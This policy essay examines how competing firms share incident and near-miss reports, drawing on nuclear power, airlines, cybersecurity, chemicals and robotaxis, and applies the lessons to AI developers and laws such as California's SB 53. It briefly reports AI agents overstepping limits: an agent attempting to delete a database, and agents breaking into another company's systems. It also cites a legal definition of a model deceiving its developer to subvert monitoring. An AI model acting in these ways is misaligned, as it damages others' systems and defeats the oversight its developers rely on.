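Gordon and colleagues propose a scheme that depends less on catching firms that conceal incidents. The sharing organisation would charge each member for the losses that the other members suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would be expected to suffer with full sharing. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay more when a rival had the accident. In theory, every firm would act as if all the losses were its own, but the organisation would have to measure the losses and know how likely accidents would have been with full sharing. That is already difficult for computer break-ins, and there is far less data on AI accidents. Competitors also seem unlikely to agree to pay for one another's losses.

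The remaining option is a mandatory minimum for reporting. Kolt and colleagues list the fear of being the only developer exposed as one obstacle to voluntary reporting, and a law that binds every developer removes that fear. If a developer loses 3 units by sharing a report, and 2 of those come from looking worse than silent rivals, the law reduces the loss to 1.

Requiring developers to report serious incidents may also encourage voluntary reports of near misses. A developer that already employs people to log and report serious incidents can report a near miss with little extra work, and outsiders know that it has the information. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining mandatory reports from AI developers with voluntary ones from the people and businesses that use their models. This would put the legal duty on the companies with the strongest competitive reasons to stay silent. Kolt and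 colleagues warn, however, that a duty to disclose test results could discourage thorough testing, much as the risk of discovery can discourage audits.

### The antitrust limit

Any arrangement in which competitors exchange information could also help them fix prices. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want the law to let companies coordinate how much security information they share but prevent them from colluding on prices. In their model, collusion raises prices and reduces sales, which could undo the public benefit of sharing. They note that antitrust law generally targets agreements that restrict output, coordinate prices or otherwise inhibit competition.

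A near-miss scheme for AI developers should therefore exclude prices, customers and release plans, which most near-miss reports wouldn't need to include. Developers' responses to a report raise a harder problem. If each developer separately decides to delay its agent because of a dangerous fault, the scheme has worked as intended. If they agree with one another to delay, the agreement may improve safety, but it also looks like competitors restricting output. Developers would probably want a regulator's approval before making such an agreement, and without it their lawyers may advise them to share less than the scheme allows.

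## How reporting among competing firms has fared

In the sharing game, rivals stop warning one another when silence is hard to detect and each can gain from another's accident. Nuclear power, airlines, cybersecurity, chemicals and automated vehicles provide evidence on whether real companies behave this way. The five industries differ in how hard firms compete, what they share and with whom, what enforces the sharing, and whether the sharing lasted.

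### One accident, every reactor

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The electricity companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body, to do so. Rees (1994) described the result in depth in *Hostages of Each Other* and judged it a surprising success. As the title suggests, the companies cooperated mainly because another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones.

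GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review for Congress, describes how INPO screened events at nuclear plants and sent the whole industry reports on those that could happen elsewhere. In early 1990, for example, INPO warned of problems with a type of relief valve, including wrongly set nozzles. It also evaluated each plant about every 17 months, against standards stricter than the legal requirements.

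INPO relies on embarrassment among peers, since it can't fine anyone or revoke a licence, and it makes sure that chief executives feel that embarrassment. They personally receive the results of plant reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

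The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews each plant and gives it a numerical rating, which the industry's collective insurer considers when it sets premiums. A poor review can therefore raise a company's insurance costs even before an accident happens.

The law also gives the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other large American reactors must contribute too, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. This is a rough version of the charge for rivals' losses that Gordon and colleagues proposed.

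INPO keeps its reports from the public. Its officials told GAO that publication would make companies defensive and less candid, and that companies would aim only to meet the legal requirements, not exceed them. But in about 12 cases over two years, the nuclear regulator, the NRC, decided against issuing a public notice about a problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. These cases were few compared with the roughly 180 notices the NRC did issue, and much of the factual information was public anyway, because plants must report significant events to the NRC. Mandatory reporting also makes INPO's job easier, since a company has little reason to hide an event from its peers once it has had to disclose it to the government.

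INPO's chief executive reported in 2010 that the average reactor, which once shut down automatically about seven times a year, now typically had no such shutdowns. Workers' routine radiation exposure had also fallen by a factor of six. These improvements weren't all due to INPO, because the NRC also changed its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island. But the sharing did last, and NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes continuous membership and 27 current members.

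### When nuclear plants had to compete

For most of INPO's first two decades, its members barely competed. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the state set to cover their costs. A household in Georgia couldn't switch to a power company in Ohio, so a company that warned another about a faulty valve lost no business. INPO's early success is therefore little evidence of how well reporting works among rivals.

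Under electricity deregulation, from the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. The other half stayed under regulated prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest over the same period. This design, known as difference-in-differences, avoids crediting the sales with improvements that happened at all reactors. The safety measures included unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure.

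Safety at the sold plants was, if anything, better after the sale, even though they produced more electricity, which could have exposed them to more accidents. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Hausman suggests that the new owners had a stronger reason to prevent breakdowns. A plant that sells at market prices loses its profits when it shuts down, while a regulated utility could recover many of its costs from customers.

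The improvement is less certain than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they used only pre-2008 data or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The two sides disagree about whether competition made plants safer, but neither reports that it made them more dangerous.

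These safety results don't measure sharing, since a new owner could have improved maintenance at its own plant while telling INPO less. The competition was also mild. Electricity buyers don't choose one reactor over another because it has had fewer close calls, so an honest report couldn't drive them to a rival. Hausman adds that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. INPO did survive, however, and its members were still sharing events after many of them had begun to compete.

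INPO now faces a harder test with the companies developing new types of reactor. They have proprietary designs and compete for investors, which makes them more like AI developers than the old utilities were. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of these companies so that they would talk to it at all, and that it had little contact with others, many of which were developing very small reactors. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

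New companies may have another reason to hesitate. Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and don't welcome new competition. This is one critic's opinion, but utility executives do make up INPO's board, and a safety organization run by established firms could set standards that are expensive for newcomers. An AI scheme run by the largest developers would raise the same suspicion.

The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted the industry to transform its own safety culture. But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists obstacles the commission saw. Offshore drilling had many more companies than the 26 utilities that owned America's reactors, its technology was more varied, and its executives worried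 about the security of proprietary techniques.

### Airlines that share data but not customers

Airlines often compete on the same routes, yet they pool information about their own mistakes. Since the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies have worked together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies the causes of accidents and agrees on measures to prevent them. Airlines adopt these measures voluntarily. Since 2007, much of the team's evidence has come from a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines employees' reports with data that aircraft record on routine flights.

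The recorded data matter because they don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. If a crew lands too fast, the aircraft's recorder captures the speed whether or not the captain files a report. An airline still chooses whether to join, but once it supplies data routinely, it doesn't decide after each near miss whether to tell the others. Airlines therefore have much less opportunity to withhold incidents selectively, which is what breaks down cooperation in the sharing game.

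Several rules keep the airlines from using the data against one another:

- MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. Airlines don't hand them to each other.
- An airline can compare its own record with the combined record of the participants, but it can't look up a named competitor.
- Members may use the results only to improve safety, and a board of industry and government representatives approves the studies that analysts carry out.
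- The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines, and federal law protects safety information that companies submit voluntarily from public-records requests.

Suppose an airline's pilots often approach a particular airport too fast. The airline can learn that its rate is twice the average and retrain its pilots. A competitor learns only that fast approaches are a problem at that airport, which it can't use in an advertisement. American airlines also generally avoid advertising themselves as safer than their rivals, probably because any mention of crashes puts people off flying.

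Fear of crashes has shaped the aviation industry from the start. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how aircraft manufacturers pressed for federal safety rules in the 1920s because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Stunt pilots, who had less to gain from public trust in airlines, opposed the rules.

The confidentiality limits what the government can do with the pooled data. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's safety inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. Inspectors could have used the data to decide which airlines to visit, but they had much the same access as a competing airline. The arrangement reduces accountability somewhat so that the industry can learn from the data, though airlines might not have joined on other terms.

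CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in a decade, and reported an 83% fall between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and cockpit warning systems contributed, so the fall doesn't measure what sharing achieved. It is clearer that the sharing has lasted, since CAST has operated for more than 25 years and ASIAS for nearly 20, through airline bankruptcies, mergers and price wars.

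### Protection for companies under attack

American companies have shared warnings about cyberattacks since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centres, usually one for each sector. Banks opened theirs in 1999. A bank that sees a suspicious email campaign can send the others the sender's address and the attached harmful code, and mark how widely they may share this information.

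Sharing information about cyberattacks ought to be easier than sharing near misses. A bank that reports an attack isn't admitting that its own product is dangerous, and its competitors face the same attackers. Even so, many members of sharing programmes receive more information than they contribute. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange through which companies and agencies can send one another technical signs of an attack. By mid-2018, only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to it, although far more were receiving its warnings.

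According to the department's inspector general, the number of warnings shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. An important federal agency stopped taking part during that period, which suggests that a system with many members can still depend on a few contributors.

Congress tried to encourage companies to share warnings about cyber threats voluntarily by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which reduces the legal risk of sharing. A company that follows the Act's procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal information, can't be sued for sharing a warning. What it gives the government is exempt from public-records laws, and regulators generally can't use that information to take action against the company's lawful activities.

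The Act also allows competitors to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. It does not protect price-fixing, dividing up a market, or exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition. Gal-Or and Ghose wanted the law to make a similar distinction.

In terms of the sharing game, the Act reduces the legal risk of sharing but doesn't show which firms receive warnings without contributing any. Contributions to the government's exchange were thin even after Congress passed the Act, so legal protection was evidently not enough there. Private centres may have done better because their members know one another and can notice who never contributes.

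The protection has also become unreliable. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), and a temporary funding law then extended it into December. As of 23 November 2026, it was in force but due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

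A longer renewal has support from business and from both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a letter of 1 November in which 35 business associations backed a defence bill, already passed by the House, that would extend the Act to 2035. The banks and utilities among the supporters also want the liability protections kept until then, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). But the Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that a long-term renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

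The two lapses were too short to show how companies behave without protection, but they may still affect future decisions. Pilots distrusted the FAA's promise of immunity after the agency had withdrawn an earlier one, and a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against building a permanent reporting system on protections that expire every few months. Industry groups have told Congress that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for AI-related cyber risks, also depends on the Act's protections.

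Even if Congress made the Act permanent, an AI developer couldn't safely assume that it covered near misses. The Act concerns threats to the security of computer systems, so a report that a developer's own agent tried to delete a database, with no attacker involved, might not qualify.

### A promise nobody checked

The chemical industry had as strong a reason to cooperate as the nuclear industry did. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The Canadian industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Companies promised to improve in areas such as accident prevention, pollution control and emergency planning.

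Responsible Care was a broad code, not an incident reporting system, but it tests whether a shared reputation is enough to make competitors keep a promise. In its early years, companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. No outside auditor checked these reports, and the association didn't publish individual companies' results, so a member that did nothing could display the same logo as one that spent millions.

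King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other American chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

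One weakness of the pollution data is that companies report their own emissions to the government. If Responsible Care made members count more carefully, their pollution would look worse than it was. Accidents are harder to miscount, and *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced them at chemical plants. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Reporting a near miss is like reducing pollution, because most of the benefit goes to others, in this case competitors.

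The American association later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Responsible Care still exists, but a scheme's survival is poor evidence that it worked, because a scheme can keep its members longer when it requires little of them.

### Racing to put robots on the road

Automated vehicles are the closest of the five cases to frontier AI. A few companies have spent billions on software whose behaviour is the product, and each wants to reach new cities before its rivals. A near miss is direct evidence of whether that software is ready.

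Voluntary disclosure by developers of self-driving vehicles was weak from the beginning. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, invited them to publish assessments of their own safety, but many companies testing vehicles never did. In 2019, after investigating a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require the assessments.

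NHTSA instead made crash reports compulsory. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 covered self-driving vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. Companies had one day after learning of a serious crash to report it, and ten days to send an update. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian. Makers of self-driving vehicles also had to report minor crashes every month. A company that failed to report risked a fine of about $23,000 a day for each violation.

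In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they have to report a minor crash of a self-driving vehicle only if it does more than $1,000 of damage. For driver-assistance systems, a crash is no longer reportable just because the car had to be towed. These changes remove some reports that were probably useless, but they also delay the important ones.

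The order has never covered near misses. Issues in Science and Technology points out that it also leaves out sensor failures and system shutdowns, and that companies have no confidential channel for reporting any of these events. Companies can also withhold much of what happened in a crash from the public. For instance, the narrative is blacked out in the public versions of Tesla's incident summaries.

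The best-known failure to report came from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but ran her over. The software didn't detect that she was trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

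California's motor vehicle department, which said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits within the month. Cruise's chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. At the end of that year General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition.

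The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt the business far more. An AI law that relied on fines of this size would give a large developer little reason to disclose a damaging incident unless the regulator could also restrict what the developer sells.

Cruise was also unusually likely to be caught, because an injured woman was in hospital, the vehicle had recorded video, and several agencies were asking questions. If the car had moved off close to a pedestrian without hitting her, the company might have had the only record and no duty to report it.

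The publicity also didn't ensure that other companies learned from the crash. Eight months later a Waymo robotaxi hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles before stopping. Issues in Science and Technology cites federal crash data showing that robotaxis have kept driving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. The software faults may have been different, but the behaviour was similar enough that a warning to test for it would have been useful. NHTSA can order a company to recall a defective vehicle, but it has no equivalent of the FAA directives that make every airline check for the same hazard.

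The article gives the small number of robotaxi companies as a reason for hope about voluntary reporting, since a handful should find it easier to coordinate than hundreds of airlines. Coordination may be easier, but it would be as hard to hide which company filed a report as it is among frontier AI developers, and each company has fewer others to learn from. Waymo also provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, so it would supply most of the lessons and receive few in return. The simple sharing game leaves out this problem because it assumes equal firms, and the same problem would arise in AI if one developer pulled well ahead.

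### Where sharing lasted

| | How hard firms compete | What they share | Who receives it | What enforces it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Little at first, more since the late 1990s | Plant events and performance data | INPO, then other members and their insurer | Peer pressure, insurance costs, a strong regulator behind them | Yes, since 1979 |
| Airlines | Hard, on routes and prices | Employees' reports and flight data | MITRE, with results going to members and CAST | Agreed rules on use, though joining is voluntary | Yes, ASIAS since 2007 |
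| Cybersecurity | Varies by sector | Signs of outside attacks | Sector centres and the government | Almost nothing, though the law protects those who share | Yes, but contributions are uneven |
| Chemicals | Varies by product | Self-assessments under a code | The trade association | Nothing at first, outside certification later | The code did, with mixed results |
| Automated vehicles | Hard, in a race to expand | Crash reports, few details beyond them | NHTSA and state agencies | Fines and loss of permits | The legal duty has, in weaker form |

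Companies in nuclear power and aviation have shared the most information for the longest. In both industries, an organisation that doesn't compete with the companies handles the information, and participating companies get back something they couldn't produce alone, such as a comparison with the rest of the industry. Both industries have a regulator that already requires reports of serious events and can stop a company from operating. Both also depend on a public that tends to blame the whole industry for one company's disaster.

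That last condition isn't enough, since chemical companies had it after Bhopal, and those that joined Responsible Care reduced their emissions no faster than those that didn't. Legal protection hasn't been enough in cybersecurity either. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to a regulator, but no independent body collects their near misses, and nobody promises them confidentiality if they volunteer that information.

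What companies disclose in their reports probably matters as well. Reporting a badly set valve or a fast landing approach reveals little that would help a rival win customers, but reporting a robotaxi's mistake reveals how good the software is. Reporting the blocked deletion would do the same, so in this respect AI developers look more like robotaxi companies than airlines.

Five cases chosen because they are well known can't establish how much of this is due to competition. The industries also differ in their age, the number of companies, the strength of their regulators and the kind of harm they can do, and there are more such differences than cases. Schemes that collapsed early may have left too little record for anyone to study. Airlines compete harder than the old nuclear utilities did and still share a great deal, so competition doesn't always prevent sharing. The robotaxi companies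 may share little because they are rivals, or because their industry is young. American airlines did not start pooling their data in ASIAS until 2007, 76 years after the US government began publishing its reports on air accidents.

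## Measuring whether a reporting system works

A reporting system can last for decades without anyone knowing whether most of the events it is meant to cover are reported. The number of reports is easy to find but often misleading. The capture rate, which is the share of those events that are reported, is a better measure, but calculating it requires finding the events that nobody reported.

### The same count from opposite causes

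The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so someone who sees only the reports can't tell which of the two has changed. The table uses invented figures for one AI developer's near misses.

| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Agents become more dangerous | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Engineers become more candid | 200 | 15% | 30 |
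| Agents become safer | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Engineers become afraid to report | 200 | 5% | 10 |

A company that sets a target of fewer incident reports can meet it by making staff afraid to report, which is easier than making its agents safer.

A count of zero is especially suspect. *Trust but verify*, a study of Zimbabwe's male circumcision programme, compared the different forms on which six sites recorded complications. Only one site's forms agreed with each other, and that site had reported no complications in three months. Direct observation found higher complication rates than the routine reports showed.

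Aviation's figures have the same problem. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives about 25 times as many reports a month as it did in its early days, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. The FAA, which funds the system, warns that people should generally not use ASRS data to estimate trends or how common different events are. Reporting is uneven because some people don't know that ASRS exists, some groups have more reason to report than others, and people may not report an event that seems minor.

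The reports can also be wrong. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and NASA does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA still considers the reports very useful for identifying hazards. One report of a misleading chart can be enough to get it corrected, even if nobody knows how many other crews it misled.

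### Looking for what nobody reported

To measure a reporting system's capture rate, researchers need a list of events compiled independently of the reports. They can then check what share of those events the system contains.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, such as a condition that developed after admission. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had a record of each event.

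The hospitals responded about 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or about 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). They had captured only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. This counts against the Institute of Medicine's view that serious events are easy to identify and hard to conceal. That view may be right about an operation on the wrong leg, but a fatal infection in a patient who was already very ill can look like bad luck.

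Staff had reported all five falls that caused an injury, but only one of 17 catheter-related events and none of the 24 cases of intravenous fluid overload. Administrators thought that for 62% of all the events, staff had probably not seen the harm as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. If staff had reported those too, 38% of all the events would have been reported. These are only administrators' opinions about why staff didn't report, but they suggest that promises of leniency would have recovered only some of the missing reports. The inspector general recommended a list of potentially reportable events to help staff recognise them.

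The 14% could be too low, because hospitals answered about two years after the events and may have lost some reports or been unwilling to release them. It could also be too high, because medical records omit some harm, which the reviewers would have missed.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found an even lower rate at three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. They compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records:

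- Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool searched each chart for clues, such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated what they found. They identified 354 harmful events.
- A computer check of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35.
- The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had 4, about 1% of the total of 393. None of the eight events in the most severe category, death, was among them.

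All of the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study, so their praise for the tool should be treated with caution. But only an enormous bias could make a good reporting system appear to catch just 4 of 393 events. A systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, found that voluntary reporting captures about 4% of what trigger-based reviews find. The inspector general's figure may be higher partly because it included specialised systems such as infection logs.

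The inspector general later repeated its study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harmful events, or 35%, and missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the rest. The new figure is well above the earlier 14%, but it also covers surveillance other than staff reports. Record reviews had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%, so hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

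The same 94 events allow a rare comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals reported 5 of the 15 events that federal or state rules required them to report to an outside body, and voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. The rate was higher for required reports, at 33% against 9%, but hospitals still didn't make most of them. The numbers are small, and the voluntary figure leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. Some of the failures probably came from confusion. One hospital didn't report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

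These studies measured harm, not near misses, which may leave nothing in a patient's chart. AI developers that keep good logs could also count near misses. An outside reviewer could take a random sample of an agent's sessions, look for blocked commands like the attempted deletion, and check how many were reported.

The sample has to be random, or a developer could offer its quietest servers for inspection. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review of a NASA survey of pilots, stressed that only probability sampling allows valid conclusions about a whole population. The survey fell short of this because NASA's team selected too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few pilots of small aircraft.

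### Estimating what two searches both missed

Sometimes no single search is thorough enough to serve as the reference. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, can then estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two incomplete lists.

Suppose a developer's engineers report 40 near misses in a year. A separate review of the logs finds 30, and 12 of these are also among the engineers' reports. The engineers therefore reported 12 of the 30 that the review found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all near misses, their 40 reports are 40% of the total, so the total is 100:

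*N* = (*A* × *B*) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different near misses, and an estimated 42 more are on neither list. The capture rate is 40% for the engineers and 30% for the log review.

Estimates from numbers this small are rough. The small-sample formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a total of about 97, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 to 129. The engineers' capture rate could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 62%.

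The method assumes that the two sources are independent, so that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption often fails. The engineers may find near misses by reading the same logs as the reviewers, or both may notice dramatic events and overlook dull ones. Either would increase the overlap, making the estimated total too low and the reporting system look better than it is. If the lists had 20 events in common instead of 12, for example, the estimated total would fall to 60, and the engineers would appear to have reported 67% of events.

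The estimate is too high if being on one list makes an event less likely to be on the other. If the reviewers skipped some events because engineers had already reported them, the overlap might fall to 6, and the estimate would double to 200. Two lists alone aren't enough to show whether they are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three.

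Someone also has to recognise when both lists describe the same event. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* used two sources, but strict anonymity rules made it hard to check the matches. A body that de-identifies its reports should therefore match them with other sources while it still has the dates and names.

Health researchers have used capture-recapture to test a real reporting system. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency of Community- and Hospital-Acquired Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injuries in French Databases* estimated that France's drug-safety database contained only 6.1% of these injuries.

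### Five health checks

Studies of capture rates are expensive, so the receiving body also needs figures it can track monthly. Each of the five figures in the table can reveal a problem, but a firm that wants to look good can manipulate any of them.

| Health check | What a bad value looks like | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported per serious event | Very few, or a sudden drop | File trivial near misses, or label serious events as near misses |
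| Share of reports from each firm | A firm files much less than its share of the activity | Split one event into several reports |
| Time from discovery to filing | Long delays, or a cluster just before the deadline | Record a later date of discovery |
| Share of serious events that followed a related voluntary report | Close to zero | File vague warnings about everything |
| Share of reports that led to a change | Close to zero | Count a reminder email as a change |

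There is no correct number of near misses per serious event, so Heinrich's ratio of 300 to 1 shouldn't become a target. Comparing a firm with its own past is more useful. If near-miss reports halve in the month after a manager disciplines someone for filing one, fear of reporting is a more likely explanation than improved safety. A rising ratio isn't always a good sign either, since a firm can raise it by hiding serious events.

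Each firm's share of reports needs to be compared with a measure of its activity. Suppose a developer runs 40% of all agent sessions but files 5% of the reports. Its agents might be unusually safe, or its staff might be less likely to report incidents. Checking a random sample of its logs for unreported incidents would help determine which explanation is right.

If only a small share of serious events follow a related voluntary report, the channel is missing the warning signs. A very high share can also be bad, because it may mean that people reported the danger and nobody acted. The share also takes years to become informative, because in a year with two serious events it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

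Not every report should lead to a change, and a target of 100% would produce many pointless new rules. The hospitals in the 2012 study changed a policy or practice after only 5 of the 40 events they had captured, but in some cases they may already have had sensible precautions. Some pressure sores, for example, develop even when a hospital has special mattresses and nurses turn patients regularly.

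Firms will find it harder to game these figures if the receiving body, rather than the firm, decides how serious an event was, whether an earlier report was related to it, and what counts as a change. The body can use logs to help check discovery dates. It would also be wise not to base fines or public rankings on these figures, since that would give firms more reason to manipulate them.

### What happens after someone files

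A reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether someone is investigating the report or nobody has opened it. In the South Australian hospital survey, staff named lack of feedback more often than any other barrier, so replying to reporters helps keep reports coming. A quick acknowledgement helps, but reporters also need to hear what the receiving body decided, even if it decided to do nothing.

Confidentiality makes this harder, because NASA can't write to a pilot about the outcome once it has returned her identification strip. Instead it publishes lessons for everyone in a newsletter, CALLBACK, as ASRS's *Program Briefing* describes. An AI scheme could give each reporter a case number, which she could use to look up what happened to her report without giving her name.

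Feedback worked in the case of the Los Angeles taxiway markings, because the airport told NASA how it would change them. Publishing a reply like that gives other pilots a concrete reason to file reports.

Staff may also file reports where the people who need them don't see them. In 11 of the 40 cases that hospitals captured in the 2012 study, staff used a specialised departmental system, and the central safety staff generally couldn't see these reports straight away. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure sore in a log of skin wounds, and the safety staff learned of it only from a summary at the end of the month. The wound specialists may well have read the entry sooner, but nobody responsible for the whole hospital could connect it with similar cases on other wards until the summary arrived.

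Even reports that reach the right office may contain too little to act on. The HHS Office of Inspector General obtained the full reporting form for only 19 of the 40 events because hospitals had kept just an outline of the rest, often little more than the type of event and its date. Only 10 of the 19 forms covered the factors that contributed to the event, which several administrators considered the most useful information.

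A receiving body should track its own performance as well as the reporters', starting with how many reports are unread and how old the oldest one is. Someone outside the body should check those figures. The organisations that accredit American hospitals told the HHS inspector general in 2012 that they looked at how hospitals used information about harm, but rarely at how well hospitals collected it. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritise the rule requiring hospitals to track and analyse harm. The office's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists that recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

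## What AI developers must report by law

California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and the European Union imposes a similar duty on developers of the most powerful models. New York and Illinois will begin requiring reports on 1 January 2027. The United States has no general federal law on the subject.

These laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred, and none would require a report of the blocked deletion. Lawyers disagree about whether any of them required a report even in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

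### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025. It sets no separate start date for reporting, so the reporting duty began on 1 January 2026 under California's usual rule for new laws.

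Frontier developers must report every "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
- Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
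- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

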